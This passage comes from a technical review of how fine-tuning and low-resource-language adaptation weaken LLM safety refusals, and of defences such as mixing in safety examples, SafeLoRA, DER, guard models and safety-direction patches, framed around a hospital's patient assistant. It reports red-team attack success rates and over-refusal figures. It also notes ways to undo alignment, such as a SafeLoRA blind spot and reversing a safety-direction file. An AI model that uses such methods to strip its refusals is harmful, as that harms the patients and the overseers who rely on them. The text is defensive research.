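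The attack prompts printed in the paper are in English. If the rest were too, the test measured how well the adapted models refused in English, and prompts in Thai or Norwegian could get different results. The test is still relevant to a hospital, because anyone who wants to misuse its assistant can write in English.

Models can also be vulnerable without local adaptation. Ministral-8B, which the French company Mistral built itself, had the highest rate in the test, 73.6%.

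Two native speakers rated the fluency of Typhoon's Thai answers at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 1.0 for Llama's. In Norwegian, the Nordic model scored 1.3 and Llama 2.6. On multiple-choice questions about each country, neither derivative did better than Llama. The fluency scores are rough because each language had only two raters, but they suggest that Typhoon's users got better Thai along with weaker safety, while Norwegian speakers got worse Norwegian as well as weaker safety. The Nordic model may be better in Swedish, which the study did not test.

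SCBX included a guard model for Thai in a later release, described in *Typhoon 2* (2024). The paper reports that this guard model outperformed Meta's, particularly on sensitive Thai subjects.

Other direct evidence is scarce. The review of 50 studies cites an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan as evidence that fine-tuning on a new language can degrade safety even when the data are harmless. But *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa by several of the same reviewers, says that harmless text in the prompt was enough to degrade safety in that experiment. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of training.

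The university group could get a much cleaner comparison by testing the hospital's starting and adapted models in both English and the patients' language. Fewer refusals in both languages would suggest that training had weakened refusals in general. If the drop appeared only in the patients' language, it would need further checking, because the adapted model might simply have become able to answer in that language.

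### When a model cannot answer

The Hausa study shows how badly a refusal rate can mislead. More than 200 million people speak Hausa, mainly in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. Lemofouet and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no further training, 500 harmful requests in Hausa and used Google's Gemini to judge the answers. The measured refusal rate was 100%.

Gemini also rated the quality of each answer, and it rated 96.2% of these supposed refusals as low quality and 0.4% as high quality. In the examples the paper prints, the model repeats words from the request or describes something mentioned in it, but never declines. The model did little better on harmless Hausa questions, and it answered one about a local food entirely in Chinese.

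The perfect score came from how the answers were labelled. Gemini could label an answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and harmless nonsense counted as safe. The researchers reported the share of safe answers as the refusal rate. They recognised this problem and concluded that the model was too weak in Hausa to give harmful advice.

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) made the opposite choice and counted only clear refusals as refusals. Dahir gave four open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. A Claude model sorted the answers into refused, complied and unclear, with "unclear" covering text that was incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Llama-3.1-8B clearly refused every request in English and 7% in Somali.

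Dahir published all three counts, so readers can work out what effect other choices would have had. The first three columns give the number of Somali answers with each label, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Refused | Complied | Unclear | Refusals among clear answers | Answers that did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 12 | 81 | 37% | 88% |
| Aya-23-8B | 5 | 4 | 91 | 56% | 96% |
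| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 | 4 | 71 | 86% | 96% |

If unclear answers count as failures, Gemma is by far the safest model in Somali and Aya the least safe. If they count as safe, as in the Hausa study, Aya and Qwen look safer than Gemma, and Aya looks safer in Somali than in English, where it complied with 17 requests. If unclear answers are left out, Gemma and Qwen tie. The same 400 answers therefore support three different rankings, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how unclear answers were counted.

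The share of clear refusals measures how often a person asking for something dangerous is clearly refused, perhaps with advice on where to find help. The number of compliant answers is a closer measure of the harm the model could do by helping. Leaving out unclear answers gives the best indication of whether safety training has any effect in the language, but it can leave very few answers to count (nine for Aya).

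Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless questions in Somali, which tests whether a model can use the language. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, Llama and Aya to 2% each, and Qwen to none. Aya refused 34% of them. Most of the unclear answers to harmful requests therefore probably came from models that could answer almost no questions in Somali.

Dahir translated the requests and checked the labels alone. Three of the four models ran in a compressed four-bit version, which may have made their Somali worse. The gaps between English and Somali are too large for either problem to explain. But these models and the one in the Hausa study date from 2024, and newer models of the same size may write Somali and Hausa better.

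For a hospital, an unclear answer is itself a failure, because a patient who describes stroke symptoms and receives garbled text has not been told to go to the emergency department. A model that answers most questions this way is unfit for patients even if its safety score is high.

### Reporting comprehension beside safety

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests about Nigerian subjects in English and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored a sample of 2,160 answers from six models, judging separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

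| Model | English: harmful | Yoruba: understood | Yoruba: harmful | Pidgin: understood | Pidgin: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13 | 8 | 1 | 87 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 8 | 11 | 50 | 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 68 | 31 |
| Aya-101 | 60 | 28 | 25 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18 | 72 | 41 | 55 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 92 | 6 | 98 | 12 |

Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87%, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 28%. Judged by harmful answers alone, Qwen3 would look like the safest of the six models for Yoruba speakers. Gemini is a much stronger candidate because it understood almost all the requests and still gave few harmful answers.

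A developer's claim that a model supports a language is a poor guide to how well the model understands it. Aya-101's training data included Yoruba, but the model understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

The comprehension scores are also flawed. GPT-4o Mini appears to understand only half of the English requests, which is implausible. It refused 47% of them, and the native speakers probably marked many of those short refusals as showing no understanding. In Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B gave more harmful answers than the number of requests it was judged to understand. Anyanwu and colleagues found that it sometimes repeated a request word for word, so a repeated insult could count as a harmful answer even if the model had not understood the request. Harmless questions, like the 50 in the Somali study, would measure comprehension better because a capable model should not refuse them.

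### Why better fluency can expose unsafe answers

Suppose a model gives a clear answer to a share C of harmful requests, either a refusal or real help, and nonsense to the rest. If it refuses a share R of those it answers clearly, then its share of harmful answers is

H = C × (1 − R)

In Dahir's test, Qwen and Gemma each refused about 86% of the requests to which they gave a clear response. Qwen responded clearly to only 29% of requests, so it gave harmful answers to 4% of all requests (0.29 × 0.14). Gemma responded clearly to 70% and gave harmful answers to 10%. By this measure, Gemma's safety training worked about as well as Qwen's, but Gemma gave more harmful answers because its better Somali let it respond clearly more often.

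Dahir read the 30 Somali answers labelled as compliance and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which was the most useful of the four models in Somali and the only one that could give someone fluent harmful advice.

Now suppose the university group trains Qwen on Somali text until it answers 90% of requests clearly, and R stays the same. Its harmful answers would rise from 4% to about 12%, and its refusals from 25% to about 78%. The training in this example did not change the model's tendency to refuse, but a report that gave only the refusal rate would show a large improvement in safety, and one that gave only the rate of harmful answers would show that rate tripling.

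In practice R is likely to change too. Benign fine-tuning often lowers it, as described above, but a model that understands a request better may also recognise danger better. Across the six models in the Nigerian study, those that understood more Pidgin tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.76). Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but Gemini shows that a model can understand a language well and stay fairly safe in it.

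Fluency also makes mistakes more believable. When asked about a local food made from millet, one version of Qwen that had been through safety training in Hausa replied that the word meant an organisation that looks after animals. The Hausa was good, and the judge model rated the answer helpful and high-quality. Patients who would ignore a garbled answer about a medicine might act on a fluent one that was just as wrong.

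The hospital's test in the local language should therefore label each answer as refused, complied or unclear, and report all three results for both the starting model and the adapted one. The test should also include ordinary patient questions, with a native speaker checking whether the answers are intelligible and a nurse checking whether they are right. If unclear answers fall and harmful ones rise, the hospital should calculate R before concluding that training has damaged the model's refusals. The calculation only helps to find the remedy, because patients face the extra harmful answers whatever the cause.

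### Safety training in Hausa

The obvious remedy is to teach the model to refuse in the local language. Lemofouet and colleagues took 10,000 harmful requests with safe and less acceptable answers from an English dataset and machine-translated them into Hausa. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, restoring harmful meaning that the software had softened and replacing Western details with local ones.

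The researchers trained Qwen with LoRA on the safe answers, using either the 3,000 corrected examples or all 10,000. They then trained each version further with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. The quality score gives full credit for answers rated high and half credit for answers rated medium, and the helpfulness score gives half credit for partial answers. All figures are percentages.

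| Version | Harmless questions refused | Helpfulness | Quality of answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| 3,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 examples, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Every version scored 100% for safety, so the safety score can't be used to judge the effect of the training. The quality score shows that fine-tuning taught the model to write recognisable refusals in Hausa. The 7,000 uncorrected translations helped, which is encouraging for institutions that cannot pay for much human editing. But even the better fine-tuned version refused about a quarter of harmless questions, two and a half times as many as the untuned model. This is unsurprising, since the training examples were all answers to harmful requests.

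DPO seems to have undone most of this. For each request x, it compares a preferred answer w with a rejected answer l and minimises

−log σ(β[(log P(w | x) − log P₀(w | x)) − (log P(l | x) − log P₀(l | x))])

P₀ is the model before this stage, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of the good Hausa refusal falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10, the loss improves, even though the model has become less likely to write either. The formula does not require the text it writes instead to be good Hausa.

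On every measure in the table, both DPO versions are close to the untuned model, and some of their printed answers are almost identical to its answers. This is a simpler description of the figures than the trade-off the researchers present, in which DPO makes refusals more precise but reduces fluency. The DPO versions refused few harmless questions probably because they had stopped refusing anything in recognisable Hausa. A mistake in loading the fine-tuned weights would produce the same pattern, so anyone who repeats the experiment should rule that out first.

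A single judge model gave all of these ratings, and no native speakers checked them. The fluent but false answer about the local food is a reason to treat the helpfulness scores with caution.

### Safety training in many languages at once

Neuwinger and colleagues used much more data. They fine-tuned several models on refusals and on helpful answers to harmless requests in 44 languages, mixed with general instructions. They then applied DPO to each fine-tuned model, using pairs of its own answers. The table gives the percentages for attack success and over-refusal on the translated HarmBench requests, which the researchers kept out of training, and for accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

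| Model and stage | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, fine-tuned | 4.3 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, then DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 1.7 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, then DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 68.5 |
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
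| Apertus-8B, fine-tuned | 3.0 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
| Apertus-8B, then DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 51.4 |

Attack success fell by more than 85% in all three models. Fine-tuning again increased over-refusal, but this time DPO reduced it while keeping the safety gains. Apertus ended with fewer needless refusals than it began with, while Olmo ended with seven times as many. Llama's rate was almost unchanged on these requests but rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal. The judge model classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of those refusals were probably right.

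The loss in mathematics should worry a hospital more, because an assistant that explains medicines may have to work out how many tablets make up a dose. Llama's accuracy fell by more than 15 points. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data and the strength of the fine-tuning caused the drop, and another team could change both.

The headline results do not include a fluency score. Given the Hausa study, this omission matters because a model that had begun to write nonsense in some languages would also have a low attack success rate. The low over-refusal rates do not rule this out, since nonsense is not a refusal either, so someone who speaks the language has to read the answers.

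The training also improved safety in languages missing from the training data, by nearly as much as in those included. This could help the district hospital, whose language may not be among the 44. The university group might therefore start with existing multilingual data and spend its limited staff time on local subjects and on checking answers. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a method for adding low-resource languages to a model, recommends having speakers of each language write the safety data, because merging the adapted model with the original helps preserve safety behaviour in English but probably not in the new language.

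The order of training may not matter much. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained the base version of Apertus, which had an attack success rate of 1.5% afterwards, almost the same as the instruction-tuned version's 1.4%. A university group could therefore teach a model the local language first and add safety training later. The group would have to include harmless patient questions in the safety training and retest the model's arithmetic at the end.

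## Ways to keep or restore safety behaviour, and what each requires

An institution can protect a model's safety behaviour before, during or after training, and it can put separate software around the finished model. A hospital that receives a finished model from a supplier has only the last two options. Researchers have tested most of these methods in English, on tasks such as school mathematics, so their results are a rough guide to how well the methods would work with nurses' answers in another language.

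### Leaving the weights alone

Retrieval leaves the starting model's weights unchanged, so no safety behaviour is lost to fine-tuning. Someone has to maintain the documents and the search software. Retrieval also does little to help a model that writes the local language badly.

Retrieval can still affect a model's safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by An, Zhang and Dredze, *RAG LLMs are not safer*, as evidence. The model's answer now depends on the retrieved text as well as the prompt, so a leaflet on paracetamol might supply exact doses that the model would otherwise have left out.

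The hospital can measure this without training anything. It runs the same harmful prompts with and without the passages its search software picks, then compares the paired answers using McNemar's test.

### Screening and selecting the training data

If the hospital does fine-tune, someone should read the data first. In *Unforgotten Safety*, an experiment by Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) indicates how much this can help. They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B their own safety training, using 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three harmless tasks. In a second round, they replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate after each round.

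| Task | Harmless data only | One-tenth harmful |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Classifying film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Writing Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

Removing the harmful examples would have prevented nearly all the damage from training on the film reviews, but little of the damage from training on mathematics. Reading the nurses' 3,000 answers would take 50 hours at a minute each.

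Bilevel data selection automates part of this work. Shi and colleagues give every candidate example i a weight σᵢ and set up two linked problems. The inner one trains the model on the weighted candidates. The outer one looks for weights that make the trained model predict a trusted set of M safe answers well:

minimise over σ: (1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(σ); safe answer)

where θ*(σ) minimises (1/N) Σ σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

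An exact solution would require retraining the model after every change to the example weights. The method instead trains one model mostly on the trusted answers, which receive at least about 94% of the weight in each step. Candidates that this model predicts badly lose weight relative to the others. A further term stops a few examples from taking most of the weight. At the end, the method keeps the highest-ranked candidates.

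They tested it on 25,000 medical replies, of which a language model had rewritten 20,000 for safety and 5,000 were known to be risky. Each selection method kept 80% of the pool. These are the shares of safe answers on PatientSafetyBench after training:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| SEAL, an earlier bilevel method | 64.7% | 82.6% |
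| The new method | 69.3% | 85.6% |

The new method did not measurably reduce medical ability, which rose from 15.1% to 19.0% for Llama and by one point for Qwen. But its 4.6-point lead over SEAL is smaller than the 5.6 points that Llama's score gained from training on a random 80% of the pool, which should contain about the same mixture as the whole. The researchers also used only one random seed. They set the share of the pool to keep equal to the share not known to be risky, a figure that a hospital would not have.

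Computing is not an obstacle, since selection and training together took 7.3 hours for Llama on one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The trusted set is harder to obtain, because clinicians had reviewed all 25,000 of its answers, which would take over 400 hours at a minute each. A hospital with 3,000 answers would do better to read them all, which would take about 50 hours at the same rate.

### Adding safety examples during training

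The simplest remedy during training is to mix harmful requests, paired with good refusals, into the task data. Alssum and colleagues tested this method, called SafeInstr, on task data that was one-tenth harmful, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. Attack success fell from 76.7% to 5.8% for mathematics, from 78.3% to 6.4% for film reviews and from 86.9% to 7.2% for code. Task accuracy changed by a percentage point or less.

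They also adapted methods from continual learning, a field that studies how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Dark Experience Replay, or DER, stores some safety examples together with the safe model's logits z, its raw scores for every possible next token. Training then minimises

task loss + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's logits for the same example. The second term grows whenever the model's scores drift from the stored ones, so it preserves more than the wording of one refusal.

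A-GEM, another of these methods, uses the gradient product that explains why harmless training can affect refusals. If the task gradient g and the gradient s on stored safety examples have a negative product, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g − (g · s / s · s) s

For example, if g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), the product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns in the first direction but stops moving against its safety examples in the second.

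Two of the methods need no safety examples during fine-tuning. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's final activations on the task data. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, though identifying those weights beforehand requires safety data. The table gives percentages after training on harmless data.

| Method | Mathematics: attack success | Mathematics: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
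|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER and A-GEM prevented nearly all the damage. How much they reduce accuracy is uncertain, because the mathematics test had 500 questions and each score has a margin of error of almost four points. The increase in over-refusal is clearer. In the experiments with some harmful data, models trained with DER refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary training.

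LwF refused only 1% to 3% of them, but its attack success rate on mathematics rose to 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful, while DER's was 3.5%. The paper also prints identical attack success rates for LwF with clean data and with a smaller share of harmful data on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

These methods need few safety examples. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, attacks on models trained with DER succeeded 2.3% of the time with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50. For the nurses' 3,000 answers, adding 5% as many safety examples would mean 150, which local staff could write or correct in the patients' language. Some should be questions that sound alarming but are harmless, paired with proper answers, to limit how often the model refuses harmless requests.

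The hospital might not do as well as these figures suggest, because Alssum and colleagues had created the model's safety behaviour themselves and replayed examples from the same dataset. A hospital rarely has the developer's safety data, but it can approximate it by recording how its starting model refuses a set of harmful requests. Mixing those refusals into the training data requires no new software, whereas DER and A-GEM require an engineer who can change the training code.

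### Constraining what training can change

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri compared with ordinary LoRA, freezes the weights and trains small edits to the model's activations. Before training, the engineer finds a few directions in the starting model's activations that are associated with refusal. With those directions as the columns of a matrix B, and δ as the edit to an activation, training minimises

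task loss + λ‖BBᵀδ‖²

The product BBᵀδ is the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. If there is one refusal direction, (1, 0), and the edit is (0.3, 0.8), only the 0.3 counts towards the penalty, so the model can learn freely in the other direction.

In the medical exam experiment described earlier, attack success was 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard and 33% to 38% with LoRA. Accuracy on the exam questions was 77.5% with RefusalGuard and 79.2% with LoRA. In a harsher test with ten harmful training examples, attack success was 2% or less with RefusalGuard and 69% to 75% with LoRA, but RefusalGuard's accuracy on school mathematics was nine points lower.

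The penalty accounts for most of the benefit. Without it (λ = 0), the same kind of training left attack success at 41%. Attack success fell to 12% at λ = 0.1 and to 7%, the starting model's rate, at λ = 0.5. As λ increased, general performance fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then to 74.9%.

The safety measurements cover only harmful requests, so they cannot show whether the model also refuses harmless ones. A method designed to protect refusals might well make this problem worse, so a hospital would have to check for it. RefusalGuard also takes a lot of engineering work, because an engineer must find the refusal directions, choose the layers and write the training code. The edits take effect while the model is running, so the hospital's serving software must also support them.

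### How SafeLoRA projects an update

SafeLoRA works on a finished LoRA adapter and requires no data or further training. Hsu and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each layer, it starts from the difference between an aligned version of the model and an unaligned one:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

In practice these are usually the developer's instruction-tuned and base versions. The directions in V define what the method calls the safety subspace. SafeLoRA turns V into a matrix that emphasises the directions alignment changed most:

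C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This is an approximation to a true projection, which would leave every update unchanged if V had full rank. SafeLoRA then multiplies the LoRA update ΔW by C and measures how similar the result is to the original:

s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If s is below a threshold τ, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW in that layer. Otherwise it keeps ΔW.

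Suppose V has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0), so that ‖V‖ = 1. Then C has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Let the LoRA update have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by C gives (0.36, 0) and (0.48, 0), which has length 0.6. The similarity is

s = 0.36 / (1 × 0.6) = 0.6

With a threshold of 0.7, SafeLoRA replaces this update with the projected one, which is 40% smaller. An update with the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0) has a similarity of 0.96, so SafeLoRA would leave it unchanged.

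In the same example, SafeLoRA would let through an update of −V, which would exactly undo the alignment in that layer, because its similarity is 1. The test checks whether an update lies along the directions of alignment but ignores which way it points along them. Those directions also reflect everything else the model learned in instruction tuning, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful training both rely on them. SafeLoRA may therefore work partly by making updates smaller.

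The calculation takes little compute, but the engineer needs the adapter as a separate file and the weights of both the aligned and unaligned models. If the supplier delivers only merged weights, the hospital must first subtract the weights of the exact starting model to recover the update.

### What the retest found

In June 2026 Vishnubhotla and colleagues retested SafeLoRA on the four models and four checkable tasks described earlier. For each model and task, they trained with two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes, which gave 20 checkpoints to choose from. They reported the most accurate LoRA checkpoint, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint. The table shows accuracy, followed by the percentage of answers to harmful questions that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe.

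| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen 8B, mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

On mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama gave less than half as many unsafe answers as plain LoRA and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The safest version lost nearly 19 points and was barely better at mathematics than Llama before fine-tuning, which scored 45.9%. On science, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions of both Llama and Qwen were less accurate than plain LoRA and gave considerably more unsafe answers. Even the safest SafeLoRA version of Qwen gave slightly more unsafe answers than plain LoRA.

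The selection of checkpoints also favours SafeLoRA in the "safest" column. Its checkpoint was chosen for the lowest of 20 noisy scores, which will usually look good even if the method does nothing, while the plain LoRA checkpoint was chosen as the best of 20 on accuracy. A fair comparison would use the safest checkpoint of each method.

SafeLoRA's largest apparent gain was for the four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions, where the share of answers Llama Guard labelled unsafe fell from 48.7% to 4.5%. However, much of the 48.7% came from single-letter answers that Llama Guard had mislabelled. SafeLoRA helped the model write coherent text again, which is useful but different from restoring refusals.

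Alssum and colleagues also tried SafeLoRA on their partly harmful data. It reduced attack success from 76.7% to 24.4% for mathematics but only from 78.3% to 72.4% for film reviews. Mixing in safety examples worked much better for both. Teams should therefore try adding safety examples first if they can retrain, and use SafeLoRA for adapters they can't retrain.

### Merging with the starting model

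Merging combines the weights of related models by arithmetic. *BYOL* uses it to add a language to an existing model. The researchers train a language expert E from the base model G, then combine it with the developer's instruction-tuned version I:

M = G + α(I − G) + β(E − G)

The difference between the instruction-tuned model's weights and the base model's carries the instruction tuning, including its safety training. The difference between the expert's weights and the base model's carries the new language. The merged model adds both differences to the base weights, multiplying the first by α and the second by β. If one weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the instruction-tuned version and 0.8 in the expert, then α = 1 and β = 0.5 give 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3.

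Language training followed by merging raised the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's average score from 36.9% to 50.9% in Chichewa and from 37.0% to 48.4% in Māori, while preserving its English performance. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, translation and truthfulness, so the scores are not evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. Merging is quick, but the language training used about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.

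Alssum and colleagues measured safety after merging with MagMax. For each weight, this method keeps the larger of two changes, the one from safety training or the one from the new task. Attack success fell from 66.0% to 16.0% for mathematics and from 46.4% to 9.3% for code, but accuracy on code also fell, from 20.7% to 14.6%. Replaying safety examples did better on both measures for code and gave much better safety for mathematics.

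For the nurses' LoRA adapter, merging with the starting model means using W₀ + tΔW, with t between 0 and 1. Setting t to 0.5 halves the correction. An engineer could produce several versions in minutes, and the hospital could look for one that keeps most of the better style and most of the refusals.

### Adding a safety direction

*Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch for models whose training data and methods are unknown. The engineer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned starting model and subtracts the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction v. The patch then changes selected weight matrices in the adapted model:

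W′ = W + λv(vᵀW)

This multiplies the component of the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. With λ = 0.2, a component of 5 along v becomes 6. The table gives the average change in points for publicly available fine-tuned models. A negative figure in the second column means more over-refusal.

| Starting model | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
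|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama models, the size the district hospital would use, the patch increased over-refusal more than it improved safety. These models had little to repair, because on average they already scored slightly higher for safety than Meta's own version. The averages also don't show that three of the eight fine-tuned one-billion-parameter models did worse with the patch on an overall score that included resistance to cyber misuse.

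The choice of harmless prompts can determine whether the patch helps. For one of those three models, replacing them with ordinary Alpaca instructions turned an overall loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. The paper also scores answers by a majority of three judges, and using only one could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss.

The paper also tests two older patches on the one-billion-parameter models. RESTA adds the difference between the aligned model and a deliberately unsafe copy of it, which someone has to create and secure. It raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly reduced over-refusal. SafetyLock, which changes activations while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points.

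For the smallest models, finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single V100, an old data-centre GPU. It requires the aligned starting model and about 6,000 prompts. The result is a small file that the hospital can remove if it does harm. Anyone who has the file can reverse the direction's sign and use it to weaken refusals, so the hospital should store the file securely.

### Guard models

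A guard model leaves the adapted model unchanged, so it suits a hospital that has only the finished model file. Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters, would need about five more gigabytes of memory when quantized to four bits and would add some delay to every message.

False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose ten of every 10,000 messages to the hospital are harmful. At the rates Li and colleagues measured on medical requests, Llama Guard 3 would block nearly all ten, along with about 740 harmless messages (7.4%). The hospital would need someone to review the blocked messages.

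Many guard models also work poorly in African languages. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in countries where people speak these languages, then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and reviewers checked and corrected machine translations. Each language has nearly 2,000 prompts, about half in a test set built from separate scenarios.

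The researchers scored guard models with F1, which combines how often a label is correct with how many of the true cases the model finds. Nearly half the existing guard models scored 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Random guessing would score about 50%, since safe and unsafe prompts were equally common. Larger models did not always score higher. Google's ShieldGemma did better with nine billion parameters than with 27 billion.

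Azime and colleagues then trained their own guard models, which performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. They also trained detectors that recognise refusals, which performed 43.9% better on average than existing detectors. A hospital that serves Hausa or Swahili speakers could also use the detectors to test its adapted model. However, the training and test prompts came from the same process, so these models may do worse on messages that patients write.

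A team can use the dataset to estimate the work needed to add a language outside the ten. Each language has between 948 and 980 training prompts, and the team would need native speakers to label them and check the translations. Azime and colleagues trained their models on data-centre GPUs, but an engineer could train a small guard model with LoRA using less computing power.

### What one engineer with one GPU could do

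The university group should keep the LoRA adapter separate from the starting model and mix about 150 safety examples into the nurses' answers. If the paired test still shows fewer refusals, the group can try a smaller correction or SafeLoRA, repeating the test after each attempt. If none of this works, the hospital can use the starting model with retrieval instead.

The table ranks the methods by how easily such a team could use them. The results come from different models and tests, so figures in different rows are not comparable.

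| Rank | Method | What it requires | Measured effect | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval with unchanged weights | Local documents and search software | Avoids any loss from fine-tuning | Retrieved text can still change safety |
| 2 | Reading the training data | About 50 hours for 3,000 answers | Without the harmful tenth, attack success was 6.2% instead of 78.3% for film reviews, and 66.0% instead of 76.7% for mathematics | Harmless data can still do damage |
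| 3 | Mixing in safety examples | About 150 examples and a new training run | Attack success fell from 76.7% to 5.8% | Possible over-refusal |
| 4 | Guard model | About five gigabytes of memory and staff to review blocked messages | Blocked 98.6% of harmful medical requests | Blocked 7.4% of harmless ones; many are weak in African languages |
| 5 | Scaling down the LoRA correction | The separate adapter and starting model | Unknown; a related merging method cut attack success from 66.0% to 16.0% | Loses some of what the model learned |
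| 6 | SafeLoRA | The separate adapter, plus aligned and unaligned weights | Unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2% on one task and rose from 3.6% to 6.7% on another | Results depend on the model, task and checkpoint |
| 7 | DER | Safety examples, stored logits and changes to the training code | Attack success fell from 66.0% to 0.5% | Refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous |
| 8 | Safety Direction Adapter | The aligned starting model, about 6,000 prompts and several judges | Safety rose by 8.5 points at one billion parameters and 1.3 at eight billion | More over-refusal; made some models worse |
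| 9 | RefusalGuard | New training code and serving software that supports it | Attack success of 4% to 5%, compared with 33% to 38% for LoRA | Nearly two points of accuracy; over-refusal unknown |
| 10 | Bilevel data selection | A large trusted set; the test used 25,000 reviewed answers | Safe answers rose from 57.3% to 69.3% | Part of the gain may be chance |
| 11 | Language training and merging, as in BYOL | Hundreds of millions of tokens, plus base and instruction-tuned weights | Chichewa scores rose from 36.9% to 50.9% | Effect on refusals unknown; too large a job for this team |

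## What hospitals that run open models have tested and disclosed

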